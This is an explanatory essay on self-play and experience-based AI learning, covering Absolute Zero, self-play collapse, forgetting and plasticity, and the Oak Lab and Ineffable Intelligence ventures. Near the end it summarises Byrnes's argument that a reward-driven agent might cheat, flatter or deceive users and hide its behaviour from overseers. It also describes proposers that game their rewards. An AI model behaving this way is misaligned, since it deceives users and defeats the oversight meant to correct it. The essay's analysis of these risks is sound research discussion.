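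The definition is precise except that it doesn't specify the observer. The same lectures may be open-ended to a first-year student but predictable to the professor's colleagues. The definition also takes account of value only through the choice of observer and of what counts as an error. A program that produced ever more elaborate but pointless puzzles could meet both conditions, and something close to this has happened in practice.

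### A model that sets its own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single language model that writes programming exercises and then tries to solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. For example, a program might reverse a word and add its length to the end, turning "cat" into "tac3". The model could have to predict "tac3", find an input that produces it, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs.

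A computer runs each proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. It also checks the answers later, so no person has to write or mark exercises. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

To decide how good an exercise is, the model attempts it several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, then

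reward for the exercise = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, and on average it does favour middling exercises, though ones on the hard side. An exercise solved once in eight attempts receives 0.875, while one solved four times receives only 0.5. The result can't be known in advance, however, and if each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the expected reward with eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 0.29 when *p* is 5 per cent, because most such exercises go unsolved and receive no reward. It peaks at about 0.65 when *p* is 26 per cent and falls to 0.50 at 50 per cent.

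The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights. Its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on standard mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests. Its overall average of 50.4 per cent was 1.8 points above the best of the comparable models, even though those models had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people.

In a version based on the general Qwen2.5-7B model, the overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises and not to propose better ones, it still reached 45.4, achieving four-fifths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on exercises that a computer could check, and little from learning to choose them well.

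As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. The model had already learned from human text, and the gain depended on what it had learned. The coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while the weaker Llama3.1-8B gained 3.2. People chose the three types of exercise, the programming language and the reward, and the model made up its own exercises within those limits.

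### Why self-play stalls

Several later systems have extended the idea. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero, which poses reasoning problems without a computer to check the answers, and Agent0, which applies a similar method to tasks that involve using tools. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*a* − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition, where *a* is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, so the reward is highest when half the attempts agree.

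These systems tend to improve for a short time and then stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline clearly at round 9. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also reports that such systems often plateau or collapse within a few rounds.

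Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, give the most informative account of the collapse. They trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written. They varied a filter, which admitted only programs that gave the same output on two runs, and the reward for the model's predictions, which depended either on the correct output or on agreement among its 16 attempts. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every program has exactly one output.

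| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Correct output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learns to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, because that earns the full reward. A solver rewarded for correct outputs also fails in Python, because the proposer writes programs whose output changes from run to run, leaving no stable answer to learn. In the tiny language, which rules out such programs, this solver remained stable. Letting a small share of bad programs through the filter did limited damage, but letting 40 per cent of them through reduced accuracy to 0.004.

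Absolute Zero already had this kind of filter, so these results suggest that it would stall, not that it would collapse. In the filtered runs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old exercises, and stopped improving after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of new proposals were entering the training pool.

The proposer can also earn its reward with exercises that teach nothing. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this when they trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After a long run, more than 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with less than 10 per cent of theorems written from ordinary mathematics problems. The proposer's theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but useless as preparation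 for anything else. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem, in which questions that look new repeatedly require the same reasoning.

To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the model scores each proposed theorem for clarity and relevance. It raised the estimated long-run success rate from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. Giving the proposer a target made a bigger difference. The system had 3,323 problems to solve, and for each unsolved one the proposer wrote a simpler, related problem. With this help, a model of 7 billion weights eventually solved more of the 3,323 than a 671-billion-weight model did in four attempts at each. When the proposer had neither the Guide nor access to the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading bad theorems and noting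 their flaws, so its scores partly reflected their own judgement.

Self-play in Go avoids these failures because the rules define what counts as a game, and the exercise gets harder as the opponent improves. A proposer that can write anything is not constrained in this way.

Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole loop. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it does on those from the next round. In the R-Zero run, this difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, so engineers could use it to decide when to stop. But gibberish would also score well as new material, so the measure is useful only alongside a check on quality.

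### Observation, action and a controller

Each of these methods automates one decision inside a training procedure that people designed. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that the procedure itself is the larger problem. Engineers decide what data a model sees, when it imitates, when it practises and when it stops. According to the paper, a model learns "essentially nothing" after a company releases it. That is fair for the weights, but too strong if in-context adaptation of the kind GPT-6 Astra showed on ARC-AGI-3 counts as learning.

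They propose an architecture with three parts:

- **System A** learns from observation, by building a model that predicts what it sees and hears. It handles large amounts of data well, but it can't decide what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences.
- **System B** learns from action, by trial and error towards a goal. It can find new solutions, but it needs a great deal of practice and a well-defined reward.
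- **System M** is the controller. It monitors a few internal signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, and decides which system should learn, from what data, and when.

A toddler with an unfamiliar toy might shake it, watch another child use it, then shake it in a different way. In this scheme, System M would detect that the toddler's actions had stopped producing useful results, direct attention to the other child so that System A could learn from watching, and then return control to System B. System A's model of the world lets System B plan without trying everything, and System B's actions supply the data needed to resolve uncertainties in that model.

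System M does not learn during the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues propose an outer loop, modelled on evolution, to set it along with the starting states of the other two. With θ as the equivalent of a genome:

*A*₀, *B*₀, *M* = Init(θ)

*A*ᵢ₊₁, *B*ᵢ₊₁ = Update(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ, environment)

The outer loop searches for the θ that minimises *L*, a measure of how badly the agent did over its life. This resembles Zador's account of evolution and learning. Disco57 also used two loops, to find a learning rule for games. The proposal here is much more ambitious because the outer loop must also find the initial knowledge and the controller.

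The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, since an entire life provides just one data point for the outer loop. A million simulated lives with a million observations each would require a trillion learning steps, and the simulators would have to be realistic and run faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues present the scheme as a blueprint, with no working system, and think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

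Like Zador, they reject starting from a blank slate. People would still write *L* and build the environments, so although the agent would direct its own learning during its lifetime, its reasons for doing so would come from a process that people set up.

### Keeping what it has learned

A learner that keeps choosing new subjects also has to remember the old ones, and neural networks are bad at this. For example, when the model that predicts the price of a flat as *w* × area is trained on one city, *w* settles near 5,000. If training continues in a town where flats cost 2,000 per square metre, *w* falls to 2,000, and the model now predicts a price of 80,000 for a 200,000 flat in the first city. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. A large network has enough weights to store both markets, but ordinary training changes any weight if doing so reduces the current error,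 even if earlier learning depends on that weight.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. It works well but requires storing the examples and spending time on them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, instead protect the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

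error on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

where *w*ᵢ\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If λ is too high, the network can hardly learn anything new. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) tests another option in *Montezuma's Revenge*, training the agent to keep imitating its earlier self while it learns. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and let a model save notes in files, although this preserves only what the model can write down and find again.

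A network can also lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes a network trained on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The network was tested only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones could not lower its score. Although the tasks did not become harder, its accuracy fell from about 89 per cent on an early task to about 77 per cent on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a network with no hidden layers. By then its weights had grown, and many of its units had stopped responding to anything.

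A simulated four-legged robot had the same problem. It learned to walk, but its performance eventually deteriorated badly when the researchers kept changing the friction of the ground.

Keeping the weights small helped, especially when combined with small random changes to them. Dohare, Richard Sutton (a leading advocate of machines that learn continually from experience) and their colleagues also developed continual backpropagation. It regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least-used units, which in effect keeps part of the network blank. With this method, the network kept learning over thousands of tasks.

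The remedies for the two problems conflict, because protecting old weights preserves skills while resetting weights makes room for new ones. Resetting a unit that looks unused may erase something the learner will need later. A self-directed agent rewarded for progress also stops practising whatever it has mastered, so it may forget those skills, and relearning them then counts as progress again. Unless its reward takes account of what it used to know, the agent could keep relearning the same few skills.

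## Is a self-directed blank-slate learner a realistic route to general AI?

Richard Sutton, who helped develop continual backpropagation, and David Silver, his former student, each launched a company in 2026 to build machines that learn from their own experience. Both expect this approach to take AI further than language models can. But only Silver's company plans to do without human data, so arguments for one venture don't always apply to the other.

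### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton set out the historical case in an essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off. The breakthroughs then came from general methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning. Many speech researchers, for example, programmed in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation outperformed theirs. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

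Deep Blue won by searching, but it also used thousands of hand-designed features to judge positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had designed the convolutional networks that won in computer vision, so human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. Sutton's essay also mentions convolution, without treating it as a problem. Sutton's lesson concerns innate knowledge *k* in Marcus's formula and leaves plenty of room for well-chosen algorithms *a*.

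Sutton's lesson isn't obviously an argument against human data either. Nobody wrote rules of grammar into language models, which improved mainly through more text and more computing power. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example. He says text let them use computing power at enormous scale, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger, so he expects reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. So far, companies have kept improving the models partly by adding reinforcement learning, which fits Sutton's lesson but doesn't support starting from a blank slate.

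### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton turned the lesson into a proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that future agents should get most of their knowledge by acting. Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than a chatbot's separate conversations. It would use software and instruments directly and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

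The learner's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how good the cake will be until someone eats it. Silver and Sutton think that rewarding a system based on experts' guesses stops it from finding ideas that the experts underrate. They make a similar point about reasoning. A system trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Either system would have needed to test its ideas against the world to get further.

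This argument is a good reason to run experiments, but it gives little reason for a learner to start without human knowledge. The physicists who came after Newton had studied his work. DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, one of the paper's main examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton's proposal is therefore compatible with starting from a great deal of human data.

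### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a more radical plan. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience", from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. It would be a blank slate in the sense that it starts without human data, but it would still need an inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies for any learner.

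Some of that bias may come from automated research. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the automatically discovered learning rule Disco57, runs reinforcement learning at the company, and Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will automate some of its research. Press coverage up to September describes the company's staff, funding and computing deals, but no technical results. The best evidence for its approach is still earlier work on games, such as AlphaZero.

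### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) reports. The lab's eventual goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so 2,000 watts would be good enough today.

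The founders base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A model whose weights stop changing at release can't do this, however much it learned beforehand.

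This argument supports continual learning, but it has little bearing on whether the learner should start as a blank slate. Javed told Sequoia Capital that "we can do as much pre-training as we want", as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton added that prior and new knowledge "should be friends". They still want to train new models from scratch, but for a technical reason. Their algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so Javed doubts that anyone could simply add them to an existing model.

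Oak Lab's first published result concerns that ability. Ordinary training, known as stochastic gradient descent, adjusts every weight that contributed to an error, including weights attached to irrelevant inputs. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and the last digit of the seller's phone number. An unusually expensive flat changes both weights, so the model absorbs some noise. In 1992 Sutton proposed an algorithm called IDBD, which gives each weight its own step size α and adjusts it by the rule

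log α ← log α + θ × δ × *x* × *h*

δ is the latest prediction error, *x* is the input, *h* is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and θ is a small constant. The sign of δ × *x* shows which way the new example pushes the weight. If the weight for floor area is too low, example after example pushes it up, so δ × *x* and *h* have the same sign and the weight's step size grows. Examples push the weight for the phone digit up and down at random, so its step size shrinks until new examples hardly move it.

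NetworkIDBD, the lab's new version, applies the idea to neural networks. The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data where stochastic gradient descent failed. It should also reduce forgetting, because a weight with a tiny step size keeps its old value. But NetworkIDBD is only one component, and continual deep learning is the second of twelve steps in Sutton's 2022 research plan.

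The later steps concern abstraction. Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that constructs features of its experience and sets itself subtasks based on them. A household robot might learn to represent "the door is open" as a feature, practise making it true, learn how long that takes and where the robot ends up, and then treat opening a door as one step in a plan. The robot would have more freedom than a proposer of programming exercises because it would choose its own subtasks, but which of them were worth pursuing would still depend on a main reward from outside.

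Sutton overstates how new the planning part is. He told Sequoia Capital that no system learned a model and then planned with it, although he expected someone to find a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans this way using abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

### Would evolution have to run again?

Zador argues that a child inherits the results of evolution's long search. If so, a machine that starts with neither those results nor human text might have to repeat that search.

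Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated its size in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Animals with neurons have existed for roughly a billion years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds in round numbers. If 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and their nervous systems averaged 10⁴ operations a second, the total is

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

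For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, and the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 would use a few times 10²⁷. The table rounds this up to 10²⁸ and also includes Cotra's figure for the computation one human brain does by about age 30. The last two rows use invented adjustments.

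| Computation | Operations | Number of 10²⁸ runs |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to about 30 | 10²⁴ | 1/10,000 |
| Evolution, on Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 10 trillion |
| Evolution, if engineers can search a billion times more efficiently | 10³² | 10,000 |
| Evolution, if simulating bodies and surroundings takes a million times as much as brains | 10⁴⁷ | 10 million trillion |

A chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule, roughly the current standard, would need 10²⁹ joules for 10⁴¹ operations, about a billion times the electricity the world uses in a year. Nobody will repeat evolution by brute force, so whether this route is realistic depends on how much of evolution engineers can skip.

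Engineers can probably skip much of evolution's computation. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and most of the 10⁴¹ operations took place in worms searching for food. Each life also provides very little information for selection, essentially how many offspring the animal left, whereas ordinary training calculates a correction for every weight from each batch of examples. Engineers can also copy some of evolution's results. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10 per cent in her overall forecast and treated it as close to an upper limit.

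The estimate isn't a strict limit, though, because it counts only nervous systems and leaves out the physics, weather and predators that a simulation would also have to compute. It could also be too low because of a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Any species that asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence will find that its own ancestors did so, even if intelligence evolved on almost no other planet. If a search of this length produces intelligence on only one planet in a thousand, the expected amount of computation is a thousand times higher. Octopuses and crows became clever separately from apes, which is evidence that some of the steps towards intelligence don't depend on luck, but neither has anything like human language or science.

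The first row of the table is more encouraging for Silver. If someone found the right learning algorithm and drives, a single lifetime of learning would take less computation than companies already use. People would also need to do the search only once. Sutton expects them to copy a trained robot and let the copy continue learning, so only the first generation of robots would have to start from scratch.

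### What would the world teach?

A learner with the right algorithm still needs an environment that contains what it has to learn. Language is the hardest case because words are conventions. A robot could not learn the English words "stone" and "river" just by dropping stones in rivers.

One reply is that agents could invent a language if they had to cooperate. Wojciech Czarnecki, who leads Ineffable's science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture-the-flag in teams. But an invented language wouldn't be a human one, and agents that only needed to coordinate an attack might never develop words for "doubt" or "last year". A better reply is that people are part of the world, and an agent can learn their language by dealing with them. Javed accepts this, and told Sequoia Capital that exposure to human culture would be part of a system's experience. The system would then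 learn from the human record after all, and the remaining dispute is whether it reads that record before or after it learns to act.

Science raises a different problem, because a learner that practises in a simulator can discover only what follows from the rules its programmers wrote. Those rules may have consequences nobody has noticed, as the rules of Go did, but a learner can't discover friction in a simulator that leaves it out. Sutton makes this criticism himself, calling any simulation of the world "microscopic". Javed responds that agents should learn their own simulators from experience and correct them when a prediction fails.

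To learn about the physical world, a blank-slate learner needs real experience, which is slow to gather. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. If each game had been a laboratory experiment lasting an hour, one laboratory would have needed about 5,000 years. Ten thousand laboratories could do the same work in six months, but only if the experiments didn't depend on one another. A plant breeder who needs ten generations, each chosen from the results of the last, has to wait ten growing seasons no matter how many fields are available.

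A learner that practises inside a learned model, as DreamerV3 does, needs fewer real trials. Slow experiments, such as growing crops, don't make machine discovery impossible, since human scientists have to wait for them too. But they make the existing record of experiments very valuable, because each published result saves a learner the time it took to obtain.

### Where would the rewards come from?

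Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. Their argument is plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't identify a reward and an environment that would lead to general competence in a practical amount of time. Squirrels have collected food for millions of years without developing general competence.

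*Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes many possible rewards for agents, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor. A neural network would combine such measurements into a single reward, and user feedback would adjust the network. Users who noticed an agent pursuing the wrong thing could correct its reward before the agent did much harm.

Steven Byrnes objected within weeks, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent that learns from reward has a reason to get it by any means that work. The tutor could obtain the exam paper in advance, and an assistant that depends on users' approval could flatter or deceive them. Engineers usually deal with this by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. Byrnes thinks that works only until the agent understands what they are doing, because an agent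 that wants what its present reward function favours has a reason to hide its behaviour from anyone who might change that function.

He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, because evolution gave most people drives that make them care about others. But nobody knows how to write those drives as a reward function, and he expects the measurements in Silver and Sutton's proposal to produce agents that are indifferent to human welfare. He also warns against taking comfort from language models, because much of their decent behaviour comes from imitating human text, which a learner without human data would never have seen.

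Silver and Sutton do not appear to have replied directly. Their published defence, which Byrnes attacks, is that people can correct a reward gradually, as they correct the goals they set for one another. This might be enough for weak agents, or for agents that plan only a few hours ahead, but it is much less convincing for the superintelligence that Ineffable wants to build, especially if its stream of experience lasts for years.

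Byrnes's objection is mainly about motives, and a badly motivated agent could still be very capable. But bad rewards can also stop an agent from learning. The curious agent that changed television channels and the solver that always gave the same answer both earned plenty of reward while learning nothing useful. This problem didn't show up in board games like Go, because the rules decide who wins and an agent can't earn the reward for winning any other way.

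### Why discard the human record?

Silver has one very good piece of evidence for learning without human data, which is that within a day AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games. A learner trained on human examples can pick up human mistakes. However, a program can replace the record of human Go games by playing against itself, but it can't replace a century of medical trials that way.

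According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton made a more general complaint in June 2026, that generative models imitate well but have no means of judging what they produce, and so can't make real discoveries. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026, when models pretrained on human text found proofs that had escaped human experts. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case because the permitted steps are known, as in a game. That is reasonable, but it means the problem is the lack of a reliable check rather than the use of human data, and a blank-slate learner would have the same problem.

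The written record is little help in some subjects. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Nobody has written down how that particular drone should interpret its microphones, so it has to find out by flying. Most physical skills are partly like this. Sutton points out that a child who is told the answer is "Paris" still has to discover how to move its own mouth to say it.

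This supports learning from experience where experience is easy to get or the human record is thin. A general system also has to handle law, medicine and conversation, so discarding that record seems to sacrifice a lot for an uncertain benefit. The experiment would still be interesting, because if a superlearner that had never seen human mathematics arrived at prime numbers, that would be evidence that the idea isn't just a human habit.

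### Cheaper ways to get the priors

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, gave the best-known description of a compromise, which is to use pretraining in place of evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate the text that evolved minds have put on the internet. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called this a "crappy evolution". He said the result is more like a "ghost" than an animal because it starts from imitation.

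Karpathy thinks pretraining both stores facts and produces general methods, such as in-context learning. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and he would like to strip most of them out and keep a "cognitive core" that can think and look things up. In Marcus's formula, such a system would have little innate knowledge (*k*) but excellent algorithms (*a*). It would come quite close to the learner that blank-slate enthusiasts want, but by removing knowledge after training instead of starting without it. Nobody has yet shown how cleanly the facts can be separated from the methods, and a system without any knowledge of chemistry may be bad at judging which chemistry to look up.

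He is also unenthusiastic about current reinforcement learning. A model may write for several minutes and receive a single score for its final answer, which training then applies to every step, including the mistaken ones. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". Turing made a similar complaint about teaching by reward alone. The problem is worst for a learner that has no other source of information.

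Most leading companies already follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and AlphaProof and Dreamer 4 used the same order. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik would go further and let a controller switch between observing and acting throughout an agent's life. Learning after release is still missing, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, especially when a model trains on one new example at a time. Javed told Sequoia Capital that, as he understands it, the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its autocomplete model in large batches. This is a form of continual learning, but it can't teach one user's copy something that only that user needs.

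Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who has worked on open-ended learning, would automate the search for priors instead of borrowing them from text. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, he proposed a system in which one part searches for network architectures, a second searches for learning algorithms, and a third generates environments for training and testing them. Disco57 is an example of the second part, and POET is an example of the third. The outer search would begin with few assumptions, but the learners it produces would inherit a great deal, as animals do.

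Clune's approach takes the evolutionary argument seriously, so it needs a huge amount of computation. He acknowledged this, and hoped that researchers could find shortcuts that evolution lacked. He and his colleagues later tried using human data as a shortcut. Their 2023 system, OMNI, uses a language model to judge which of the tasks an agent could learn next are interesting, so that the agent doesn't waste time on endless trivial variations. The language model can judge this because it was trained on text that reflects what people find interesting.
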